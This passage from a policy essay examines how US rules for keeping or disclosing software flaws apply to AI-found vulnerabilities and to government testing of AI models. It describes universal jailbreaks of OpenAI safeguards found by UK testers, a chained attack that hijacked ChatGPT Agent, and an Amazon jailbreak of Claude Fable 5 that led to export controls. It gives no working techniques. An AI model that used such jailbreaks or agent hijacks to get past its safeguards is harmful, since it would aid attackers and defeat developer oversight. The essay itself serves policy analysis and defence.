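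The overload is not a general excuse for secrecy. The government can help speed up patching, for instance by sending the maintainers a tested patch with the report or by paying for the work. Maintainers also have good reason to deal with a flaw that reaches the board before most other reports, because an agency has normally confirmed that it is real and may have a working exploit to prove it. Anthropic put the average time to patch one of its high or critical findings at two weeks.

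Disclosure has become riskier in one respect, because attackers can now use AI to study patches. Anand took 30 minutes to build a working exploit from a published patch for React, a common tool for building websites. Attackers did not need the official patch to study the PHP flaws, because a video demonstrating them came out by accident and a security company published its own fix six hours early. The official patch left out older versions of PHP.

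Google's researchers saw attackers exploit only 0.23 per cent of the flaws published in 2026, according to Help Net Security. But half of the flaws they thought AI had found would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine, compared with 26 per cent of the others. They also rated only 39 per cent of the AI-found flaws as low risk, compared with 69 per cent of the others. They thought this difference in risk was probably largely because research programmes assign AI to audit infrastructure and other sensitive software. An intelligence agency would probably do the same. Attackers began using one AI-found flaw, in a remote-access product from BeyondTrust, within four days of its publication.

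AI may also change the value of keeping a flaw secret. Aitel and Tait argued that an agency cannot count on replacing a flaw it discloses. That argument is weaker if the NSA can find a substitute with an AI model in a few days. But defenders are using the same models to remove flaws, so the agency might find fewer substitutes in well-maintained products.

Together, these changes make it hard to justify long-term retention of flaws in phones, browsers and other products that update themselves. The case against retention is less clear for old equipment and neglected libraries, and it depends more than before on whether the government helps repair them.

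### Healey and Daniel's call for change

In *After the Flood: Moving Beyond the U.S. Vulnerabilities Equities Process* (September 2026), Healey and Daniel argued that the coming surge in AI-found flaws "demands changes" to how the United States retains flaws for offensive operations. The criticism is notable because Daniel had publicly defended the process in 2014, when he set out his nine questions, and Healey's estimate that the government kept only dozens of flaws had helped answer the charge that it was hoarding them.

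In an October interview with AFP, published as Khaleej Times' *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026), Daniel said he expected "a pretty chaotic period" in which organisations would face a mass of flaws and patches of very uneven importance. Many reported flaws, he said, are not real or affect software that is never exposed to the internet. He hoped that within two or three years companies would use the same AI tools to check software before releasing it. If they do, the strain on the equities process may ease, but only after a period in which agencies, criminals and rival states all have more flaws to choose from.

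The charter does not seem suited to that period. According to CPO Magazine, the NSA and CISA have reportedly used Mythos to look for weaknesses in government code and networks. If the NSA found 400 serious flaws that way, the same number as Cloudflare, discussing each for ten minutes would take the Equities Review Board almost 67 hours, and it normally meets once a month. Agencies could agree to disclose most of the flaws without a debate, but experts from every interested agency would still have to read the submissions and respond within five business days. Under that pressure, they might defer to the agency that found the flaws.

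The board could save time by deciding on groups of flaws. For example, it might order agencies to immediately disclose any flaw they find with a commercially available model, because others can run the same search. Only exceptions would then need a full discussion, but an agency might claim an exception for every flaw it wanted to keep secret.

Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises an article that calls for governments, vendors, infrastructure operators and emergency-response organisations to treat disclosure as a coordinated national and international effort. The US government had by then ordered similar coordination, at least domestically.

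### Gold Eagle

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse". Under section 2(d), the clearinghouse is to coordinate scanning so that organisations do not duplicate each other's work. It is also to find and confirm flaws, and to help decide which to repair first and how to distribute the patches. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily.

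The clearinghouse opened on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* says it belongs to the Treasury and has support from the Pentagon, Homeland Security and CISA. In August CISA and the Treasury launched a tool that takes in reports, checks them and removes duplicates. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, a report that meets CISA's requirements then opens a case in VINCE, the agency's existing disclosure platform.

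The White House (2026) promised patching "at a speed and scale never seen before". Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reported that experts considered the government's promises overblown, though they thought the Gold Eagle clearinghouse could help organisations decide what to patch first. The clearinghouse could also improve decisions about which flaws to retain, because its tool has to recognise when two people report the same flaw. If CISA published how often that happens, the board would have a current measure of rediscovery instead of two studies from 2017.

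The order gives the NSA an advisory role. The Treasury had to consult the directors of the NSA and CISA and the National Cyber Director when it formed the clearinghouse. The order does not specify whether the NSA may see the flaws that companies submit, and the White House announcement mentions the NSA's parent department but not the NSA. The agency has a larger role under section 3 of the order, which covers testing AI models.

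Section 2(d) does not forbid the government to retain or exploit a flaw that a company submits. The closest rule is in CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, a policy older than Gold Eagle, under which the reports CISA collects "are not subject to adjudication by the VEP participants". CISA made a similar promise when it set up bug reporting for federal agencies, according to ITPro's *CISA launches security bug reporting program*. A company that submits a flaw through Gold Eagle and gets a VINCE case can therefore expect CISA to work towards a patch without first asking the board whether to keep the flaw secret.

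That promise does not clearly cover flaws that the clearinghouse discovers through its own scanning, or reports that never qualify for VINCE. It also keeps the board from voting on a flaw but does not stop another agency from using it. Suppose a bank reports a flaw in its accounting software, CISA tells the vendor, and the NSA hears about it. Because the vendor already knows, the NSA could exploit the flaw without review until users installed a patch. Maintainers are so far behind that this might take many months. There is no public evidence that this has happened.

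*GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), a late-July briefing by the law firm K&L Gates, noted that the administration had not explained what confidentiality protections applied when companies submitted flaws. The version in the National Law Review adds that the main legal protections for companies that share information about flaws were authorised only until 30 September 2026. *Policy Pulse* criticised the order in June for setting up coordination for scanning and patching but no standard for disclosure.

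A short rule could close much of the gap by barring every agency from using a submitted flaw for anything except defence. The NSA might object that it would lose an intelligence source if it had already found the flaw itself. The rule could exempt flaws that the agency had recorded before the company submitted them. But the submission would still prove that someone else had found the flaw, and the board should treat that as a reason to reconsider keeping it secret.

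### Glasswing as a private equities process

Project Glasswing can be described as a private equities process, because a company, Anthropic, decides who learns about a flaw and when. Anthropic chose the first 50 or so partners and, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic also decides which open-source projects to scan and how quickly to send its reports. A software company in the programme could search its code with the model months before a competitor outside it.

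Anthropic's role only partly resembles that of the Equities Review Board. The board mainly decides whether the government should use a flaw against someone, whereas Anthropic has no spying operation that would benefit from secrecy. *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets out Anthropic's principles for reporting the flaws its models find so that maintainers can fix them. The company's interests are commercial. It gains publicity from impressive totals and goodwill from the partners it selects, and both could influence its choices without anyone intending harm.

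Delay can still leave users as exposed as deliberate retention would. By 2 November outside firms had confirmed 6,009 of Anthropic's findings, but only 1,862 findings had gone to maintainers through that route. Some of the rest are duplicates or bugs that maintainers would not bother to fix, and Anthropic may have reported others directly. But the company acknowledges that it has not yet reported many confirmed flaws because it lacks the capacity. If even a quarter of the difference are usable flaws, Anthropic has about 1,000, far more than the dozens Healey thought the government kept in 2016. Someone who stole that list could do a great deal of damage, as the Shadow Brokers' leak of a much smaller collection showed.

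Anthropic is more open about its numbers than the government. It publishes how many findings its reviewers have checked, how many it has reported and how many have patches, whereas the government's 2023 appendix gave only the number disclosed. Anthropic also keeps a public ledger that lets outsiders check some of its later claims. When it records a flaw, it publishes a hash, which is a short code computed from the details. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that it matches the earlier entry.

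The Equities Review Board could borrow this method by publishing a hash for every flaw it retains. When the government later disclosed a flaw, the public could see how long it had kept it. Hashes would have shown this for the ten flaws reconsidered in 2023. The number of hashes would reveal how many flaws the government holds, but the board could add dummy entries if that were too sensitive.

However, Anthropic does all this by choice and could stop or change the rules at any time. An organisation left out of Glasswing has no board to appeal to, and no outside body has a right to inspect the list of unreported flaws. Governments may also become more closely involved, since Anthropic said in May that it would work with the United States and its allies to bring in more partners. If an intelligence agency became a partner, it could use the model to look for flaws in other people's software,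 and the government, rather than Anthropic, would decide whether to disclose or retain them.

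## Weaknesses that government testers find in AI models

A government body that wants to test an AI model before its release needs the developer's help. In return, the developer expects to hear about any weakness the testers find. The arrangement resembles coordinated disclosure, except that the developer has agreed to the search in advance. OpenAI has voluntary agreements of this kind with CAISI and UK AISI, and its account of their work in 2025 describes in unusual detail what happens to a finding.

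### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025 CAISI tested the security of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses websites and carries out tasks for its user. Early access helped CAISI's experts learn how the product worked, and they later attacked the released version. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the experts found two new flaws that could have let a skilled attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

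At first the two flaws looked harmless because other protections prevented their exploitation. OpenAI says CAISI made this misjudgment, while CyberScoop says OpenAI's engineers did. CAISI then combined the flaws with a weakness in the AI agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. If the testers had dismissed the flaws as too minor to report, OpenAI might have left them in place until an attacker found the same combination.

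CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day. In the router example, the company could have waited more than two weeks to be told, even if every agency had favoured disclosure. But the speed of this repair is a poor guide to how fast a developer can remove a weakness in a model, because the two flaws were traditional software vulnerabilities, which a programmer can patch. Fixing either one might have been enough to stop the attack. OpenAI does not say whether it also made the agent harder to mislead.

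OpenAI disclosed the flaws publicly on 12 September 2025, about two months after the tests. NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, issued a statement that referred readers to posts by OpenAI and Anthropic for the details. The delay spared customers from hearing about the attack while it still worked. The evidence for the one-day repair comes from OpenAI, which made the repair.

### UK AISI and the safeguards on OpenAI's models

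UK AISI's work with OpenAI took much longer, from May to August 2025. The institute tested the safeguards that stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping someone make a biological weapon. Its testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which are single techniques that work on many forbidden requests.

OpenAI gave UK AISI's testers advantages that a real attacker would lack. They could use unreleased versions of the safeguards and models with some guardrails removed. They could also read the reasoning of the AI systems that monitor conversations for danger, and OpenAI turned off the account bans that would normally have interrupted their testing. The two teams met about once a week as UK AISI attacked the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI attacked again.

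UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, and to others by correcting how it enforced its rules or retraining its classifiers, the separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests. The institute concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off so many alerts that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user before they found one.

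A report to OpenAI was therefore one step in a repair that lasted months, whereas a router vendor can often fix a flaw with one patch. UK AISI claimed that breaking the safeguards had become more difficult and easier to notice, but not that it had become impossible.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report published on 23 April, described the model's safeguards as the company's strongest yet. The Decoder reports that UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that defeated them on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated its safety system several times, but UK AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

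So the public knew that the safeguards had failed and roughly how much effort it had taken, but not whether the fix worked. The finder of a software flaw can usually test a patch by running the old exploit again. Repeating an old jailbreak is a less reliable test, because the developer may have blocked one wording while a slightly different one still gets through. Testers have to look for new variations, which requires time and access to the final version.

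UK AISI's finding also shows why the word "jailbreak" is too broad to guide decisions about disclosure. A technique that works on every hacking request is far more serious than one that gets a single rude answer. Anthropic and its Glasswing partners have drafted a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which Anthropic published when it brought back its model Claude Fable 5 after a shutdown in the summer of 2026. The draft is still one company's proposal, but a common scale would let government testers decide in advance which findings they must report to the developer the same day.

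Developers can also stop cooperating before testers have found anything to report. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, says that Anthropic declined to give UK AISI the model before its launch on 1 September 2026, although it gave access to similar American organisations. A year earlier, Anthropic had described giving government researchers access to systems at several stages of development. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* notes that UK AISI can still find problems by testing the model later, but too late for Anthropic to change the safeguards before launch. A rule about what testers must disclose would not prevent this, because the developer decides whether they get access.

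### DeepSeek, a developer without an agreement

On 30 September 2025, eighteen days after OpenAI's post, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI said in the title that it had found "shortcomings and risks". It published another evaluation, of DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 1 May 2026. A letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) describes the earlier work as research on significant security vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's models. The letter does not mention a private warning to the company. As far as it shows, CAISI told DeepSeek and the public at the same time.

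Budd, a Republican, says publishing lets researchers and businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". This makes practical sense because the DeepSeek models are open-weight, which means anyone can download them and run them on their own computers. DeepSeek could fix a weakness in its next version, but it could not change the copies already in use. Users are therefore best placed to reduce the danger, by switching models or adding their own safeguards, and a private report to the developer would not reach them.

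Publication also served American commercial and political interests. Budd praises CAISI for showing publicly how Chinese models compare with American ones, and describes this as part of a contest for leadership in AI. The contest gives the government a reason to publicise weaknesses in Chinese products that it does not have for American ones, though this does not make the findings wrong.

The different treatment can also mislead people comparing American and Chinese models. The public learned about ChatGPT Agent's flaws from a post about successful cooperation, after OpenAI had fixed them, but learned about DeepSeek's from a critical government report. DeepSeek's models may well be less secure, but a fair comparison would require running the same tests on both companies' models and counting unfixed weaknesses the same way.

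CAISI then stopped publishing its findings. On 26 June 2026, in response to a Wall Street Journal report that the center had been ordered to stop, Budd asked the White House to let it publish again "to the extent possible". In November the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) described the center as no longer publishing research and having no permanent leader. By then it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October it still issued advice with the NSA and CISA on handling AI agents that take significant actions without being told to, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

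The end of published evaluations probably matters most for models like DeepSeek's. CAISI can still tell OpenAI privately about a weakness in one of its products, and customers benefit when OpenAI fixes it. But a hospital or small business running an open-weight Chinese model can't learn of a weakness from CAISI unless CAISI publishes it.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

In May 2026 CAISI still seemed to be gaining influence. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that CAISI had new agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, and had renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. But spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should do the testing, according to a Washington Post report cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026).

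President Trump's 2 June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), created Gold Eagle and gave the NSA the leading role, at least for hacking. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up a testing process and a framework for early access.

Testers use a "classified benchmarking process" to measure what a model can do in cyber operations. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models. A hacking task might be to break into a practice network without human help. The NSA's director uses the results to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model", the order's term for one that has reached a capability threshold. The director first consults other officials, including the head of CISA and the president's science adviser.

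Under the voluntary early-access framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building would be covered. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those partners. The 30 days therefore end at the first limited release, which may come well before public release.

The order does not name CAISI. The three lead agencies must consult several bodies, including the Commerce Department, acting through NIST. The order does not cancel CAISI's own agreements with developers, and section 3 covers only cyber capabilities, so it does not apply to tests of whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. But the NSA decides which models need special handling.

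Sources disagree about how voluntary the system is. The order states that section 3 does not authorise mandatory licensing of AI models. But developers cannot opt out of the NSA's benchmarking, because only the early-access part depends on their agreement (Breaking Defense, 2026). *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank highly critical of the administration, calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Its evidence includes GPT-5.6, which OpenAI first released to a small group at the government's request. A company that has seen the government restrict a competitor's models could reasonably feel it has little choice about sharing its own.

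The White House told major developers in August that open-weight models are outside the early-access programme, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The NSA could still download such a model and run its classified benchmark on it, but the results would not be public, unlike those of CAISI's DeepSeek evaluations.

### Whether findings must go back to the developer

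Section 3 does not firmly require the government to tell a developer what it finds. The closest provision has the agencies "sharing such assessments with AI developers and researchers as appropriate". It sets no deadline and does not define "appropriate". Budd reads the order as letting the NSA's director decide when to share. This is possible, but the sentence that gives the director a decision may be only about which models are covered.

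It is also unclear which findings the provision covers. "Such assessments" are measurements of a model's hacking ability. If the NSA's testers found a jailbreak while running the benchmark, the agency could argue that the sharing provision does not apply, because the jailbreak is a finding about the model's safeguards rather than its hacking ability. The developer would probably need to know about the jailbreak more urgently than about the benchmark score.

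The order has no rule on whether the government may keep a finding for offensive use. However, the early-access provision calls for "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, use and nondisclosure, which could include a restriction on such use. For instance, a developer might agree to provide a model only if the NSA reported every weakness within two days and used none of them in operations.

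Any such terms would be in the framework itself or in agreements with individual companies. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the government had met its 1 August deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained or who had seen it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). It may contain a clear duty to report. The lack of a public rule is not evidence that the government is withholding findings from developers, but it means outsiders cannot check whether it is.

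The timing of a report matters as well as the duty to make one. OpenAI needed one business day to fix the attack on ChatGPT Agent, so a warning on the 29th day of early access might have been enough. Its work with UK AISI on biological safeguards took more than three months. If the NSA found a similar weakness in a model's hacking safeguards, even a report on the first day would leave too little time to repeat that process before the planned release. The company would have to delay the release, restrict access or release the model with a known weakness.

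### Testers that also run operations

The UK AI Security Institute says it works with developers to help governments understand the risks of AI and to help companies make their systems more secure. Neither purpose gives it a reason to leave a jailbreak unfixed. CAISI also had little to gain from leaving the flaws in ChatGPT Agent unfixed once it had shown that its attack worked. Both bodies can decide quickly whether to disclose a flaw because neither has an operation that a fix would disrupt.

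The NSA also has to weigh the intelligence it could gain from a flaw. If it had found the same attack while officials in a hostile government were using ChatGPT Agent to manage their email, it might have been able to read whatever those officials could read until OpenAI repaired the flaws. It would have had to decide whether to keep that access or tell OpenAI, though it might still have chosen to tell OpenAI at once.

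Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in August 2026 that "we want access to all the models". According to New York Times reporting summarised by Defense One, the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos to check American networks and to see how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. An agency that uses a model for such work may have an interest in how the developer responds to its tests. If it reports that the model is alarmingly good at hacking, the developer might restrict the abilities that the agency wants to use.

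The NSA is worth involving because its staff know how capable states break into networks, so they can design harder and more realistic tests than most civilian bodies could. Some secrecy is also sensible, even when nobody plans an attack. Detailed results could reveal which techniques the agency knows about, and a developer that had the exact tasks might train its next model on them, which would make the scores meaningless. The NSA could avoid most of these problems by keeping the tasks classified and giving the developer only the score and a general description of the model's abilities. Jailbreaks are harder to handle this way, because the developer usually needs the details to fix them.

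Civilian testers also have interests that could affect what they publish. CAISI and UK AISI depend on companies for early access and might soften a public criticism to keep it. They also depend on their governments. The Associated Press reported that staff at the renamed CAISI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, and that critics feared this could lead to altered or muted findings. CAISI is poorly placed to resist such pressure because its budget is only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has no operational use for an unrepaired flaw, but officials above it may have their own reasons to keep a finding quiet.

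## The Fable 5 jailbreak of June 2026

Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, the US government ordered it to stop foreigners from using the model. Officials had just learned of a jailbreak that researchers at another company had found. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 that evening, and customers did not get it back until July. The order was the government's first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

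### From the release to the directive

Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model on 9 June, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping hackers. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 that week and found a way around its safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic, as a finder would in coordinated disclosure. The government learned of the finding almost by accident on Thursday 11 June, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day.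 Jassy added that the hacking abilities of all the leading models worried him. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, says officials heard that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken Fable 5, but does not name them.

The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened on Friday. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an administration official said the government spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without further details. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, claimed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,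 had dismissed the risk and refused to fix the jailbreak. Both accounts could be partly true, since officials can press a company for hours without showing it their evidence.

Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any "foreign person" access to either model, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). This covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, because export law can treat releasing technology to them as an export to their home country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m.

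Lutnick had probably used what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that such a letter imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation would need. Commerce had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

The letter's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. An essay for the Harvard Law Review called it odd that Commerce had cited a rule about a defined set of countries in an order covering all foreign nationals. The letter also did not specify which military uses the models made possible.

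A jailbreak of Fable 5 also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was available to selected partners. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, describe an earlier dispute that might explain it. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the lab had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. Even so, the NSA was reportedly pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, so the jailbreak may have been only part of the reason for them.

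### How the dispute ended

Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross negotiated by phone on Saturday with Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown and the company's public policy chief, Sarah Heck, according to Quartz (2026). Senior technical staff from Anthropic then went to Washington, but by Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. Officials reportedly wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many security experts say no developer knows how to build.

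On 26 June, Commerce let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, citing "significant progress" in its work with Anthropic, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 model handles it. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

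Lutnick's letter of 30 June also relied on three promises from Anthropic. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, lists them: the company would look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to bring back the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or "should circumstances change". The letter set no criteria for doing so and gave Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

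Anthropic itself announced that it would also give government testers earlier access to its models and their safeguards, notify officials of significant jailbreaks, provide computing power for government research, and take part in the clearinghouse that became Gold Eagle.

Commerce said it had reassessed the risk of foreign diversion, according to Cyber Security News (2026). But it did not say publicly whether the jailbreak had been serious enough to justify withdrawing the model.

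### Two accounts of severity

Anthropic said in its first statement, reprinted in IT-Online's *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (2026), that the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". A non-universal jailbreak works on only one or a few kinds of request. Besides what officials told it, Anthropic had read a report that it believed was the basis for the order. The company said the jailbreak had revealed a few minor, previously known software vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

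Anthropic published more detail on 30 June. Fable 5 had identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit one. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic asked eight other models, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, to reproduce the exploit demonstration, and all eight succeeded.

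The administration's account came mainly from Sacks. Rozenshtein recounts that Sacks wrote that a "highly credible trusted partner of both Anthropic and the USG" had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety, but he wrote that weekend that the issue, "while serious, should be easily resolved".

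The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because officials and Anthropic were partly answering different questions. Officials seem to have asked whether Fable 5 would produce something an attacker could use, while Anthropic asked whether it would produce anything an attacker could not get from another model. Exploit code can be dangerous even if another model would also produce it.

The second test seems better for deciding whether to withdraw a model, since an attacker who loses Fable 5 can switch to one of the others. However, Anthropic's results do not fully meet it. They show that other models could match what was in Amazon's report, which covered only what the researchers had tried. Someone using the same technique on a harder target might have got more from Fable 5 than from Haiku 4.5. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-level models, but no independent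 tester has published a check of this.

Both sides also had reasons to slant their accounts. Anthropic was testing its own product after filing to go public. The administration had been disputing military use of the company's models with it for months, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the controls. Sacks denied that the two disputes were connected, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

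Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little reason to exaggerate a weakness in Fable 5. That makes it more believable that the jailbreak worked, but is not evidence of how much harm the jailbreak could do. According to Spencer Fane, more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, though they would have needed Amazon's report to judge the details.

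The most useful independent opinion is CAISI's, but it reached the public through Anthropic, and CAISI itself did not release its tests. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the repair and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, testers in the Commerce Department thought highly of safeguards that the government had treated as inadequate.

### The handling compared with the VEP

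Even if the equities process covered model weaknesses, it would not have handled this jailbreak, because Amazon had told Anthropic about it and the charter treats a flaw that the vendor knows about as publicly known. The comparison is still useful because the charter settles in advance several questions that officials had to improvise answers to in June.

| Step | Under the VEP charter | In the Fable 5 case |
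|---|---|---|
| Receiving the finding | An agency submits it to the NSA, as secretariat | Amazon's chief executive told White House officials and the Treasury Secretary |
| Verifying it | The submitting agency describes it, and experts from interested agencies discuss it | The government published no account of its checks |
| Deciding | A board representing ten agencies | Commerce, after White House and Treasury officials had joined the talks |
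| Criteria | The 25 considerations in Annex B, with disclosure as the default | No published criteria for judging a jailbreak |
| Developer's reply | None before the decision | Phone calls before the order and negotiations after it |
| Record | Internal records and an annual report | Private letters, which journalists obtained |

**Receiving and verifying the finding.** Jassy could take the finding to the Treasury Secretary, but a researcher at a small security firm with a more serious jailbreak could not have. With a fixed contact point, officials would have given both the same hearing. They could also have used it to ask Amazon for a written report detailed enough for someone else to repeat the test.

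At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. A member of Congress pressed him on whether his bureau had done that evaluation, and he said the job belonged to CAISI, S&P Global (2026) reported. He did not say what CAISI had found or whether it had repeated Amazon's test before the letter went out.

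**Agencies with a say.** Kessler also said the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. The departments of State, Defense and Energy review export licence applications, but Commerce can send an "is informed" letter without their formal approval. Digital Today, citing Politico, reports that Bessent, Cairncross and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, held an emergency meeting after Jassy's warning. But an informal meeting includes only those invited. The VEP charter would have given the State Department a seat, and it might have pointed out that allies would lose a tool for defending their networks.

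**Criteria.** Annex B's considerations are unweighted, but they at least make officials consider the same things. Anthropic's draft severity scale would do something similar for jailbreaks, by scoring each on four points:

- how much it lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow
- how many different hacking tasks it works on
- how much effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people can obtain it

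For Amazon's jailbreak, the only public evidence on the first two is Anthropic's own account, and there is too little to score the last two with confidence.

Anthropic was able to argue its case before the decision, which a vendor cannot do under the VEP. But when the Equities Review Board votes to disclose the router flaw, the company receives useful information and can decide how to respond, whereas Lutnick's order took two products off the market, with criminal penalties for disobeying. A company needs a proper right of reply to an order like that, including access to the evidence, and the VEP offers no model for one.

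When Just Security examined the case, the government had not published the order, the reason for it or its legal basis. Amazon's report, the government's technical assessment and the detailed terms of Anthropic's commitments also appear to have stayed private. Keeping the technique secret was sensible, especially before the new classifier was ready. A short summary of the jailbreak's severity, who had tested it and which other models could do the same would have revealed much less. However, the VEP's own published record does not set a high standard.

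The charter's timetable would have been far too slow. If Amazon's finding had entered the process on 11 June, agencies would have had until 22 June to respond, allowing for a federal holiday. If they disagreed, their experts could have kept talking until 1 July, the day Fable 5 returned. A procedure for jailbreaks in widely used models would need to produce a first assessment within a day or two.

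### What a standing procedure could have changed

Anthropic said in its first statement that it had already checked the capability in the report against other models. Government testers could probably have run a similar check over the weekend, because they had worked on Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. UK AISI had developed its own jailbreak, according to CNAS, and Anthropic released the model anyway. With an agreed procedure, officials would have learned whether Amazon's finding was worse than the ones they already knew about.

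There is a reasonable case for acting before such a check is finished. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and a serious jailbreak could have spread quickly. *Under the Radar*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to the administration, defends the order as putting Americans' security ahead of company profits. But the government could have asked for a few days' suspension, with an agreed condition for lifting it, while CAISI repeated the test. Instead, the licence requirement applied "until further notice", and Anthropic had to negotiate without knowing what result would satisfy Commerce.

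A better procedure might not have kept Fable 5 online. If officials mainly wanted to limit foreign access to Mythos, a finding that the jailbreak was minor would not have changed their minds. But they would have had to defend the controls as limits on foreign access, and might have written an order covering only Mythos 5. CNAS proposed a standing process for such incidents on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline.

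The case gives less support to a board that weighs offence against defence. There is no public evidence that any agency wanted to keep the jailbreak for its own use, and none could have kept it from Anthropic, which heard about it from Amazon first. The NSA reportedly wanted tighter control over who could use Anthropic's models. It was also reportedly using Mythos already, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards would have added little to its hacking abilities. The conflict that the Equities Review Board exists to settle would have arisen if the NSA had found the jailbreak itself, Anthropic had not known about it, and a foreign target had been relying on Fable 5.

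## Whether AI findings fit the charter and its reasoning

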